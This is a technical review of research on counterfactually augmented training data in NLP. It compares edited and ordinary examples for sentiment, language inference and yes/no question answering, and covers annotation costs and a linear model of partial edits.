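When all the unedited words were replaced with noise, BERT lost 13.6 points on Yelp, 14.4 on Amazon and 17.7 on tweets. Those words make up most of a review, so little readable text was left, which probably hurts a model that uses context more than it hurts one that counts words. With only 10 to 30% of the unedited words replaced, BERT scored slightly above 85% on Yelp, against 83.7% with none replaced. But the noise-free scores seem to come from a different training run, so this small gain may have little to do with noise. BERT's noise-free scores on IMDb and on edited reviews are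 identical to those in the 2019 paper, and replacing a tenth of the unedited words raised its accuracy on edited reviews by a suspiciously large amount, from 82.2% to 92.8%.

It is also unclear how well the unedited words alone predict the label. In a 2019 experiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited words from the training reviews instead of replacing them. An SVM trained on the remaining words scored 57.8% on IMDb, and BERT scored 49.2%. The SVM scored 76.7% in the later experiment that replaced the edited words with random ones, although deletion and random replacement should have similar effects on a classifier that counts words.

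The researchers repeated the noise test with Longformer, a relative of BERT built for long texts, on an older set of film reviews in which people had highlighted the words that showed the sentiment. Noise on the highlighted words lowered Longformer's accuracy by 14.0 points in-domain and 26.4 on Yelp. Noise on the other words lowered it by 17.3 points in-domain but only 3.9 on Yelp, which fits the prediction of a smaller loss out-of-domain. The paper's text describes the 3.9-point change as a gain, but its table shows a fall from 88.6% to 84.7%.

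### The same test in language inference

For NLI, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted the words that justified the label. They kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. No neutral pairs qualified, so the model chose between entailment and contradiction, and guessing would score 50%. They tested out-of-domain performance on MultiNLI, whose pairs come from many kinds of writing and speech. Its "matched" and "mismatched" parts are both out-of-domain for a classifier trained on SNLI.

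Because of the ten-word minimum, many of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words, so the same percentage of noise destroyed more of the highlighted ones. Another experiment used pairs in which the numbers of highlighted and other words were within 30% of each other. The table shows BERT's accuracy in both experiments.

| Pairs used | Test set | None replaced | Highlighted words replaced | Other words replaced |
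|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten highlighted words | SNLI | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 |
| At least ten highlighted words | MultiNLI matched | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |
| At least ten highlighted words | MultiNLI mismatched | 77.9 | 52.5 | 72.8 |
| Similar counts | SNLI | 90.0 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Similar counts | MultiNLI matched | 74.1 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| Similar counts | MultiNLI mismatched | 76.1 | 54.4 | 61.1 |

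Adding noise to the other words never raised accuracy on MultiNLI. In pairs with at least ten highlighted words, it lowered accuracy by about 5 points on MultiNLI and 6.2 on SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues count this as support, because noise on the highlighted words lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more on every test set. But pairs with similar numbers of highlighted and other words give a fairer comparison. In those pairs, noise on the other words lowered accuracy by 12.2 and 15.0 points on MultiNLI and 15.1 on SNLI. If those words were merely shortcuts, noise on them should not lower accuracy that much in a new source.

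The likely reason is that in NLI no word is evidence for a label by itself. "Amazing" suggests a good review almost anywhere, but "dog" supports entailment or contradiction depending on the other sentence. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, found that people had highlighted 21% of the vocabulary as evidence at least once in the film reviews, and 80% in the NLI data. When most words count as evidence somewhere, it makes little sense to divide the vocabulary into causes and shortcuts.

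They also trained models to predict the label and mark the highlighted words at the same time. If human highlights identify the causes, this should help out-of-domain. It often did for sentiment, even with highlights on only a quarter of the reviews. BERT rose from 78.1% to 85.3% on Amazon but stayed level on Yelp. ELECTRA, a similar pretrained model, rose from 72.8% to 79.0% on Amazon and from 79.0% to 84.5% on Yelp. It did not help for NLI, and ELECTRA's score on MultiNLI matched fell from 86.5 to 82.0.

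### Words chosen by software

Highlights and edits cost money, so Kaushik and colleagues checked whether software could find the causal words instead. They tried attention, which is the weight a Bi-LSTM puts on each word, and saliency, which measures how much a small change to a word's representation would change the prediction. They then repeated the noise test on the seed reviews, using the words each method chose instead of the edited words. The table shows the change in accuracy on Yelp, in percentage points, after replacing all the words of one kind.

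| Who or what chose the words | SVM: chosen words replaced | SVM: other words replaced | BERT: chosen words replaced | BERT: other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | −28.4 | +1.5 | −31.4 | −13.6 |
| Attention | −4.0 | −5.5 | −14.8 | −26.2 |
| Saliency | −7.7 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −30.6 |

Only the words that people changed gave the predicted pattern. When attention was used to choose the words, noise on the other words did more harm than noise on the chosen ones for both classifiers. Choosing words by saliency came closer to the predicted pattern for the SVM but gave the opposite pattern for BERT.

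This suggests that the editors supplied information the classifiers lacked, but the tables don't show how many words each method picked, and replacing fewer or less common words does less damage. On the older highlighted reviews, the SVM's scores after noise is applied to the chosen words are identical for attention and saliency at every noise level. This looks like a copying error, so that half of the comparison is best left aside.

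### From the toy model to real text

Kaushik and colleagues "freely acknowledge the speculative nature of this analysis". They concede that real text is messy, while the features in their model are neatly separated, and that closing the gap will take more theory and experiments. They claim only that the model is a useful way to state two views of what an edit does and to suggest things to test, not that it fully explains CAD.

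They also concede that shortcuts don't always fail in a new source. What a classifier learns about genre from book reviews may still hold for audiobooks, so adding noise to the irrelevant words might not help. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. When the predicted gain doesn't appear, as for BERT on Yelp, one can always say that the shortcut held there. A sharper test would need an independent measure of which shortcuts hold in each source.

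The argument also relies on editors changing only what the label requires. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, warns that when annotators decide what to change by intuition, it is hard to know what robustness the edits guarantee. In 2019 Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even perfect edits would be partly detectable, since a positive horror review is more likely to be an edit than an original, but the editors' habits may also have helped BERT. For NLI, BERT did little better or slightly worse than always choosing the more common class.

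Later work gives firmer guarantees under stricter assumptions. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, study medical notes, where a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis because certain patients go to certain caregivers. They rewrite each note in the style of other caregivers and keep the diagnosis. They prove that if the rewriting is accurate, training on enough of these notes amounts to training on data in which style and diagnosis are unrelated. They also prove that the best classifier for such data has the smallest possible worst-case error across all the ways style and diagnosis could be related in a new hospital. These edits change the shortcut and keep the label, the opposite of CAD, so someone has to know the shortcut beforehand.

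*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) is closer to CAD. It applies the argument to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The method edits an answer to change one quality that should affect the score. It assumes the irrelevant features stay the same, so they cancel out when the reward model compares the original answer with the edited one.

Joshi and He also accept the causal argument, but in their version of the model, training on the edited data guarantees a robust classifier only if the edits change every feature that bears on the label.

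## The evidence that it adds nothing: language inference and question answering

NLI ought to suit CAD, because SNLI has many shortcuts for edits to remove. In 2019 Kaushik and colleagues tested NLI classifiers on original and edited SNLI pairs. BERT fine-tuned on original pairs lost more than 30 points on pairs with an edited premise, but it did much better on those pairs after training on original pairs and their edited versions together. This shows that a model can learn to handle edited pairs by training on them, but supporters of CAD claim that the model will also do better on pairs from other sources.

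Huang and colleagues found that counterfactually augmented data (CAD) did no better than the same amount of ordinary data, in a paper for a 2020 workshop on negative results in language processing. Another 2020 study, on yes/no questions, also found roughly equal performance, but the researchers interpreted this as support for using edited examples. Much of the disagreement depends on how much it costs to edit an example.

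### Three training sets for language inference

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on the CAD set of about 8,300 pairs, on the 1,700 seeds inside that set, and on a random sample of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They drew the ordinary sample five times so that the comparison wouldn't depend on a single draw.

For each round of training, the researchers made 20 runs, each with a randomly chosen learning rate, batch size and random seed, and compared median scores. Luck is therefore much less likely to affect these results than the sentiment tables of 2019 and 2020, which have no repeated runs. They also used each training set's own validation pairs to decide when to stop a run, so they didn't tune any model to the out-of-domain test.

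The test set was the MultiNLI validation set, 20,000 pairs with premises from ten sources. Huang and colleagues found that CAD beat the seeds alone but did no better than an ordinary sample of the same size. A team with 1,700 labeled pairs would therefore gain about as much from adding 6,600 ordinary pairs as from adding 6,600 edits.

### "And false is not true"

Huang and colleagues also used two diagnostic collections, which group test pairs by the skill or weakness they probe. The first contains pairs that a program generated from MultiNLI in six categories: antonyms, numerical reasoning, word overlap, negation, length mismatch and spelling errors. The second is part of GLUE, a suite of language tests, and covers word meaning, sentence structure, logic and world knowledge. The researchers scored performance on the GLUE pairs by the correlation between predicted and correct labels, which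 is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

In most of the ten categories, models trained on CAD and models trained on the ordinary sample did about equally well. The clear exception was negation, where models trained on CAD did worse than those trained on ordinary pairs or on the seeds alone. The CAD set contains all the seeds, so the 6,664 extra pairs made the models worse on negation, which extra training data for the same task seldom does.

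The negation test is a challenge set made by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's validation set. The same change would turn the SNLI hypothesis "The man wears glasses" into "The man wears glasses and false is not true". The added clause is true whatever the premise says, so the correct label doesn't change. But a classifier that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction will tend to label the pair a contradiction, even if the premise describes a man with glasses.

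Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that already existed in the seed examples. Joshi and He later found that this had happened in the NLI edits.

The negation failure is in one category out of ten, and the test sentences end in the odd clause "and false is not true", which a model could handle badly for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that training on CAD yields "less robust models", which is broader than what they found. Still, negation is among the best-documented shortcuts in SNLI, and CAD was supposed to weaken such shortcuts, so a failure there matters more than a failure on spelling errors would.

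They tried one more challenge set but left it out of the detailed results because accuracy on it was consistently below 3%. Those scores were too low to rank the training sets, but they do show that 8,300 pairs of either kind were far too few to fix every known weakness.

### Counting word sequences

Edits helped no more than ordinary pairs, even though each one shows precisely which words decide a label. To find out why, Huang and colleagues measured how varied the text was by counting the distinct *n*-grams (sequences of *n* words in a row) in each training set. For example, "The man wears glasses" contains one 4-gram, two 3-grams and three 2-grams.

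| Length of sequence | Ordinary pairs (8,300) | CAD (8,300) | Seeds (1,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The CAD set is five times as large as the seed set but has only twice as many distinct 4-grams, about 70% as many as the ordinary sample. The count is low because editors were told to change as little as possible. By these counts, each edit added about three new 4-grams on average, while each extra ordinary pair would have added nearly six.

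Huang and colleagues suggest that training on CAD beat training on the seeds alone because CAD had more varied wording, as any larger training set would. If so, the opposite labels contribute little, and adding four edits of each seed is a rather repetitive way to get more text.

The counts only partly fit that reading. If variety alone drove accuracy, the ordinary sample should have beaten CAD on MultiNLI, since it had over 40% more distinct 4-grams, but it didn't. Perhaps the model learned something from the contrast between a seed and its edits that made up for the narrower wording. Or perhaps accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changes between 42,500 and 60,200 distinct 4-grams, in which case we can't learn much about either kind of data from the comparison. Training on ordinary pairs trimmed to the same number of 4-grams as the CAD set would have helped to separate these explanations, but Huang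 and colleagues didn't do this.

The baseline was also a little more varied than newly collected data would be. SNLI's workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, but few of the 8,300 pairs drawn at random from 570,000 share a caption. Paying for 8,300 new pairs by the same method would cover only about 2,800 captions, so the text would be more repetitive. CAD may therefore have a small advantage on a fixed budget that this comparison doesn't show.

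### Yes/no questions on a fixed budget

The other negative evidence comes from question answering. *Natural Perturbation for Robust Question Answering* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020), an earlier version of the paper on the cost ratio, builds on BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of yes/no questions. BoolQ has about 16,000 questions that people typed into Google, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. A model reads the question and the passage and answers yes or no.

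Khashabi and colleagues gave crowd workers a BoolQ question with its answer and asked them to flip the answer by adding or removing at most four terms in the question. Workers kept producing new versions until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer. Three workers then answered each new question, and the researchers dropped it if the three didn't agree or if the passage didn't settle the answer. Another round of workers answered each question by itself. One original question was whether there will be a season 4 of the television series *Da Vinci's Demons*, and the answer is no. One worker changed it to ask whether there was a season 3, and another changed it to ask whether there will be no season 4. The answer to both is yes.

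This produced 17,323 questions from 4,064 seeds, a little over four per cluster on average. Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on samples from this collection and averaged each result over five random samples. They tested on the original BoolQ test questions, 339 questions that experts had edited for Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, and 260 unedited yes/no questions from MultiRC, a reading test. Only MultiRC is out-of-domain in the sense of coming from a new source.

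Their main experiment had a budget of 1,500 units and clusters of up to four questions. The table applies their budget formula, *b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*, to clusters of exactly four.

| Cost ratio *r* | Cost of one cluster | Clusters | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |

The ordinary method gives 1,500 unrelated questions at any ratio. At *r* = 0.33, the buyer could instead get 3,000 questions built from 750 seeds. At *r* = 1, the alternative is 1,500 questions built from 375 seeds.

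Khashabi and colleagues found that at *r* = 0.33, training on clusters was about 10% more effective on the expert-edited questions and 5% more effective on MultiRC. The gain was roughly 3 to 5% at *r* = 0.6 and had mostly disappeared at *r* = 1. Based on these results, they recommend buying edits up to a ratio of about 0.6.

They also ran a separate experiment that varied cluster size from one question to four. With the total held at 3,700 questions, cluster size made no real difference to accuracy, though in a later version of the paper they say this of only two of the three test sets. With the number of clusters held at 1,000 instead, accuracy rose steadily as clusters grew, but so did the amount of data.

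The gains at low prices therefore come from quantity. At *r* = 0.33 the edited training set is twice as large as the ordinary one, and doubling a training set of 1,500 questions would normally help whatever questions were added. The test sets are also small. A gain of 5% on 260 questions is about 13 more right answers, and averaging over five training samples doesn't make those questions more representative. Workers had also edited their questions until a RoBERTa model became unsure, so the edits targeted the kind of model that the researchers then trained, and another model might have gained less.

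### The loss in the appendix

An appendix to the same paper contains a less favorable comparison, which has received less attention than the budget curves. Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full BoolQ training set (about 9,400 questions), on the full training set of their edited collection (9,727 questions), and on both together. The first two sets are nearly the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent.

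| Test set | Always the commoner answer | BoolQ | Edited collection | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.2 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| MultiRC | 63.4 | 76.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Expert-edited questions | 50.7 | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 |
| The collection's own test questions | 53.2 | 68.7 | 78.4 | 81.1 |

Training on the edited collection gave better results only on the collection's own test questions, where it led by 9.7 points. It scored 7.5 points lower on BoolQ and 6.2 lower on MultiRC. On the expert-edited questions it was also behind, but the gap was 1.8 points, or six questions out of 339, which could easily be chance.

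This result looks worse for edits than the tie at *r* = 1. Both comparisons hold the number of questions fixed, but their baselines differ. For the baseline in the budget experiments, Khashabi and colleagues drew one question from each cluster of the edited collection. If they could draw any question in a cluster, as their description suggests, many of the "ordinary" questions were themselves edits, without the seed questions they came from. In the appendix, the baseline is the real BoolQ training set, whose questions people typed because they wanted to know the answer.

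Those questions might be hard to replace. Clark and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of BoolQ questions can be answered by spotting a paraphrase in the passage. The rest need some inference, which they attribute partly to nobody having asked the searchers for yes/no questions. An editor who can see the answer and may change four terms is likely to write a narrower question. But the appendix comparison covers one pair of training sets with no repeated runs, so the 6-point loss on MultiRC (16 questions) is a rough figure.

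### One tie and two conclusions

Khashabi and colleagues see the tie at *r* = 1 as a strength. If a question from a cluster is worth as much as an independent one when both cost the same, then clusters are the better choice whenever their questions cost less. Huang and colleagues, citing the same paper, report that this kind of data brings little benefit after controlling for dataset size and collection cost. Joshi and He write that edits help in question answering only when they are "much cheaper" than standard examples, whereas Khashabi and colleagues call a cost ratio of 0.6 "moderately low".

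Both sides are describing the same curves, and neither disputes that an edit is worth about as much as a new example in the budget experiments. For NLI, Huang and colleagues' own result on MultiNLI amounts to the same thing. Whether edits are worth buying therefore depends on their price, about which the two sides make different assumptions. Khashabi and colleagues expect edits to be cheap. Huang and colleagues assume that an edit takes a crowd worker about as long as a new example, and conclude that, for training, there is "no obvious value in crowdsourcing augmentations under current protocols".

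CAD can also have side effects even when accuracy is tied. In NLI, the edits made the models worse on negation, which would count against CAD if both kinds of data cost the same. Huang and colleagues don't rule out that edits could become useful for training. They suggest that experts might guide crowd workers toward the shortcuts that need breaking, but leave open how to find those shortcuts and which edits would break them.

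### What an edit costs

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for each edited question. They didn't know what a BoolQ question had cost, so they used an estimate of $0.60 based on a typical question-writing task, which gives *r* = 0.33. But for BoolQ, Clark and colleagues paid annotators to search a Wikipedia article for a passage with the answer, not to write questions, and they describe this search as "quite expensive". An edit reuses the passage, so for data like BoolQ the true ratio might be lower than 0.33.

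Evidence from natural language inference (NLI) and question answering suggests that counterfactually augmented data (CAD) adds nothing to out-of-distribution robustness. In the pilot studies for the first CAD paper, workers needed about 5 minutes to revise a film review and 4 minutes to revise an NLI sentence. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision, plus $0.15 for each check of an NLI pair. The price of a revision was slightly more than Khashabi and colleagues' guess for a new question.

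Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared writing hypotheses from scratch with editing existing text. A pool of 19 professional annotators produced five NLI training sets of 8,500 pairs each. In the baseline method, annotators saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses from scratch, one per label. In two of the other methods, they started with text they could edit or delete, which was a copy of the premise in one method and a similar sentence from Wikipedia in the other. The researchers expected the ready-made text to save time, but annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per premise with every method.

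| Source | Task | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khashabi and colleagues | Edit a yes/no question | not given | $0.20 |
| Khashabi and colleagues | Write a new question (assumed) | not given | $0.60 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Edit a film review | about 5 minutes | $0.65 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Edit an NLI sentence | about 4 minutes | $0.65 |
| Bowman and colleagues | Write three hypotheses from scratch | 3 to 4 minutes | not given |
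| Bowman and colleagues | Write three hypotheses from ready-made text | 3 to 4 minutes | not given |

Three hypotheses in 3 to 4 minutes is little more than a minute each. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about 4 minutes to edit one sentence, so by a crude comparison an NLI edit takes three times as long as writing a fresh pair. At that ratio, the time needed to write 1,500 fresh pairs would produce only 150 clusters of one original and three edits, or 600 examples. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, since one group used casual crowd workers in a pilot and the other used trained annotators who got regular feedback.

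The two groups also measured different things. Bowman and colleagues' annotators weren't editing an existing pair to flip its label, and they could delete the text they were given if it hindered them.

Ready-made text saves typing, but their result suggests that typing wasn't the slow part. An editor still has to read the premise, understand it and think of a sentence that fits the label, just as an annotator writing from scratch does.

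In sentiment classification, the price argument counts against edits. The IMDb dataset already held 50,000 labeled reviews when Kaushik and colleagues began, so an extra ordinary review cost them nothing, while an edited one cost $0.65. Edits save no money until the ordinary reviews run out, so the case for them has to rest on the gains in comparisons between training sets of equal size.

### Fewer shortcuts but no better transfer

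Bowman and colleagues also trained models on their five datasets, which gives another equal-size comparison between edited and freshly written NLI data. The editing methods did remove shortcuts. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. When annotators started from a copy of the premise, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no equally strong one replaced it.

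The table shows results for RoBERTa-large. The first column of scores gives the accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis, so a lower figure means fewer shortcuts. The second gives ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI. The GLUE figures are correlations multiplied by 100. SuperGLUE is a set of eight harder language tasks. For these, the researchers fine-tuned the model first on the NLI data and then on each task.

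| How annotators wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | MultiNLI | GLUE diagnostic pairs | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 57.9 | 81.5 | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| By editing a copy of the premise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 35.5 | 69.6 |
| By editing a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.6 | 33.9 | 70.3 |

Editing cut the hypothesis-only score by 13 to 18 points, yet the edited data did worse on the GLUE pairs and SuperGLUE, with mixed results on MultiNLI. All three datasets raised the SuperGLUE score above the 67.3 reached without any NLI data, and the one with the most shortcuts raised it most.

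MultiNLI may not be a fair test of CAD, because its workers wrote hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's and left many of the same shortcuts. In a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs, 407 of the 461 hypotheses with the word "no" were contradictions, so a classifier that relies on negation does better there. The same concern applies to Huang and colleagues' main result, but not to the GLUE pairs, which experts wrote. Training on edited data did no better on those pairs in either study.

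Another possible explanation is that annotators who start from ready-made text label less consistently. Bowman and colleagues did no second round of checking, and they suspected that even their baseline annotators had departed somewhat from MultiNLI's labeling standard. They themselves think that open-ended writing produces creativity that is useful for training, and that the shortcuts are a tolerable side effect.

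### When new examples can't be had

Supporters can reasonably reply, as Khashabi and colleagues themselves do, that a tie is still useful to someone who can't get more ordinary examples. They mention languages with little available text and projects with limited real user data. In their experiment, about 950 clusters of edited questions did as well as 3,700 separate ones. Huang and colleagues' result on MultiNLI can be read the same way, since 1,700 seeds and their edits did as well as 8,300 ordinary pairs.

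The appendix to the question-answering paper offers the most direct support. When Khashabi and colleagues added the edited collection to all 9,400 available BoolQ training questions, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.8% on MultiRC and from 71.1% to 76.4% on the expert-edited questions, but fell by 0.6 points on BoolQ. The MultiRC gain amounts to only six more correct answers, but the expert-edited gain amounts to 18.

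The reply applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. Anyone who can hire people to edit NLI pairs or reading questions can usually hire them to write new ones, often from the same captions or passages. Editing has a real advantage only when the examples must occur naturally, such as searches by people who don't know the answer or doctors' notes about their patients. These studies also leave the example of small languages untested. Khashabi and colleagues worked in English with a model pretrained on an enormous amount of English text, and a model for a language with little text would have much less pretraining data.

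## What happens when edits change only some of the relevant features

Edited examples did not outperform ordinary ones in language inference and question answering, although they should have if the causal argument is right. Joshi and He offer an explanation that is compatible with the argument. They propose that a classifier trained on edits learns to ignore whatever the editors leave unchanged, including both shortcuts and any robust features the editors happened not to edit.

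In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis, which follows from it, is that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" and gets a contradiction. Because only the verb changes, the word "two" appears once with each label, just as "horror" does in the film reviews, so a classifier that counts words gives it no weight. But changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false, and a classifier that had learned only from the verb would miss that.

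### Complete and partial edits in a linear model

Joshi and He work this out in a model in which the label comes before the text, as in the second version of the model by Kaushik and colleagues. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average of each feature depends on the label. Their model allows any number of features, but the results are the same with just three:

*a* = *y*√*m* + noise

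*b* = *y*√(1 − *m*) + noise

*h* = *y* + noise

Here *a* is a robust feature that the editors change, *b* is a robust feature that they leave alone, and *h* is a shortcut such as the word "horror". The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The squared averages of *a* and *b* add up to 1, so *m*, the squared average of *a*, is the share of the robust evidence that the edits cover. In the training source, *h* is as informative as *a* and *b* together.

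A linear regression trained on unedited data gives each feature a weight equal to a third of its average, so the shortcut *h* gets 0.33. The ideal classifier gives *a* and *b* weights equal to half their averages and gives *h* a weight of zero.

An edit flips the label and moves some features from the old label's average to the new label's average. If the editor moves both *a* and *b*, the edited example looks like any other example of its new label, except that *h* keeps its old value. The correlation between *h* and the label in the edits is then equal and opposite to the correlation in the seeds. The two cancel in the combined data, so the regression gives *h* a weight of zero and recovers the ideal classifier exactly.

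If the editor changes only *a*, the label flips while *b* keeps its old value, as *h* does. In the combined data, neither *b* nor *h* is related to the label, so the regression ignores both, and nothing in the data shows that *b* is a robust feature and *h* is a shortcut.

The table gives the weights when the edits cover a quarter of the robust evidence (*m* = 0.25).

| Classifier | Weight on *a* | Weight on *b* | Weight on *h* |
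|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Trained on unedited data | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Trained on seeds and partial edits | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

### How much the edits have to cover

Neither trained classifier is ideal, because one uses the shortcut and the other ignores most of the evidence. Joshi and He compare the two classifiers' errors in a new source where *h* is pure noise, measuring error as the average squared difference between a classifier's prediction and the ideal classifier's.

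For the classifier trained on unedited data, the error is 1/6, or about 0.17, whatever the value of *m*. For the one trained on partial edits at *m* = 0.25, the gap is 0.43*b* − 0.15*a*. This averages 0.30 for one label and −0.30 for the other, with a variance of 0.21, so the error is 0.30² + 0.21 = 0.30. The general formula is

error = (1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*)).

Partial edits are worse than no edits at *m* = 0.25, and the two are tied at *m* = 0.5. At *m* = 0.9, partial edits are far better, with an error of 0.03.

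Joshi and He's Proposition 1 puts the tie at about 0.767 instead, because one term in the appendix proof treats the average product of the edited and unedited robust features as zero. These features are independent given the label, but both follow it, so they tend to have the same sign. Another term in the same formula accounts for this correlation. Omitting it from the first term overstates the error of partial edits by *m*(1 − *m*)/(1 + *m*). The printed formula gives 0.45 at *m* = 0.25 and 0.07 at *m* = 0.9, and at both values it ranks the methods in the same order as the corrected formula. The rankings differ only when the edits cover between 50% and 77% of the evidence.

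Partial edits and unedited data also tie at *m* = 0.5 on two other measures. The first is accuracy in the new source, which Joshi and He don't calculate. The ideal classifier scores 84.1% and the one trained on unedited data scores 76.0%. Training on partial edits gives 69.1% at *m* = 0.25, 76.0% at *m* = 0.5 and 82.9% at *m* = 0.9. The second is the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal ones. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* uses this measure and calls the same fault "myopia". Its formula gives a tie at 0.5 with the values used here.

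That formula also covers shortcuts of other strengths. If *S* is the squared average of *h*, which is 1 in the example, the tie comes at *m* = 1/(1 + *S*). Edits are therefore worth having when they cover more than 20% of the robust evidence if the shortcut is strong (*S* = 4), or more than 80% if it is weak (*S* = 0.25).

The result also depends on how the shortcut *h* behaves in the new source. If *h* pointed to the wrong label there as strongly as it pointed to the right one in training, the classifier trained on unedited data would score 50%, and training on any partial edit would give higher accuracy. If *h* still pointed to the right label, the classifier trained on unedited data would score 92.1%, more than the ideal classifier, and even complete edits would lower accuracy. MultiNLI is partly like the second case, since it has many of the same shortcuts as SNLI.

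Nobody can measure *m* for real text, so the model can't predict whether a particular set of edits will help. But it may explain why results differed between sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI). To reverse the sentiment of a long film review, an editor has to change most of the passages that express an opinion. Nearly all the sentiment edits that Sen and colleagues sorted changed emotional words, but 75% also involved negation and 39% involved hedging. An NLI hypothesis is one short sentence, and a single edit is usually enough to change its label.

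Even in sentiment analysis, the edits seem to miss some relevant features. In *Unlock the Potential*, RoBERTa trained on CAD was more likely than RoBERTa trained on the original data to classify positive SST-2 sentences as negative, and its mistakes tended to be on sentences with a complicated structure. For example, it narrowly classified a sentence beginning "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style" as negative, while the model trained on the original data gave it a 0.99 probability of being positive. Minimal edits mostly swap words and leave sentence structure alone, so the theory predicts this kind of mistake. But the paper gives only five such sentences, all chosen to illustrate the point.

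### Training on one edit type at a time

Robust features are hard to identify in real text, so Joshi and He used the grammatical form of an edit as a stand-in for them. They sorted the edits in two datasets into six types, using rules from earlier work on generating counterfactual text. The datasets were the NLI data of Kaushik and colleagues and the edited yes/no questions that Khashabi and colleagues built from BoolQ. The table gives the number of examples of each type, counting both seeds and edits.

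| Edit type | Example | NLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement | "saw" becomes "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |
| Word replacement | "swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | "the man" becomes "the tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | "the lazy person" becomes "the person" | 562 | 44 |
| Quantity | "many children" becomes "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Negation | "is fetching" becomes "is not fetching" | 200 | 683 |

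The first three types make up 84% of the NLI examples, and negation 3%. If each type reveals different robust features, some features hardly appear in the edits.

For NLI, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of those seeds, with one edit type per model. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested every model on each of the six edit types, using test sets that contained both seeds and edits, and averaged the results over five training runs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

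| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on insertions beat the baseline by 4.4 points on insertions but fell 7.4 points behind it on word replacements and 14.3 points behind on negations. An inserted word such as "tall" usually adds a detail that the premise doesn't settle, which makes the pair neutral. A model trained only on such edits learns little about how replacing a verb can contradict a premise. Models trained on word replacements beat the baseline on word replacements but did worse than it on the other five edit types.

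Models trained on phrase replacements don't fit the pattern. They did slightly worse than the baseline on that type of edit and better on three of the others. Joshi and He think this is because phrase replacement is a broad category that covers other types, including word replacement.

The 14-point negation result is less dramatic than it looks, because it amounts to about 11 of the test set's 80 examples. The choice of training examples also matters. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment in an appendix with five different samples of the training data, the harm from word replacements disappeared. Models trained on word replacements beat those trained on ordinary pairs on all six types, by 1.1 to 3.4 points on the five they hadn't seen. Models trained on phrase replacements also beat the ordinary-pair models on every type. Joshi and He describe most of their trends as consistent across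 samples, and edits still helped most on their own type. But the evidence that edits can do harm on other types now comes mainly from models trained on insertions, which still trailed the ordinary-pair models by 4.0 points on word replacements and 9.0 on negations.

The harm also nearly disappeared when the edits were a small part of a larger training set. With 7,000 examples, of which 700 were edits of one type, no model was more than 1.5 points below the baseline on any type. Models trained on insertions now matched the baseline on negations, at 77.3%. Joshi and He attribute this to the many ordinary examples, which keep the model from relying too heavily on one kind of edit. The more recent NLI method in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* still retrains the model with a loss designed to prevent over-emphasis on the added data.

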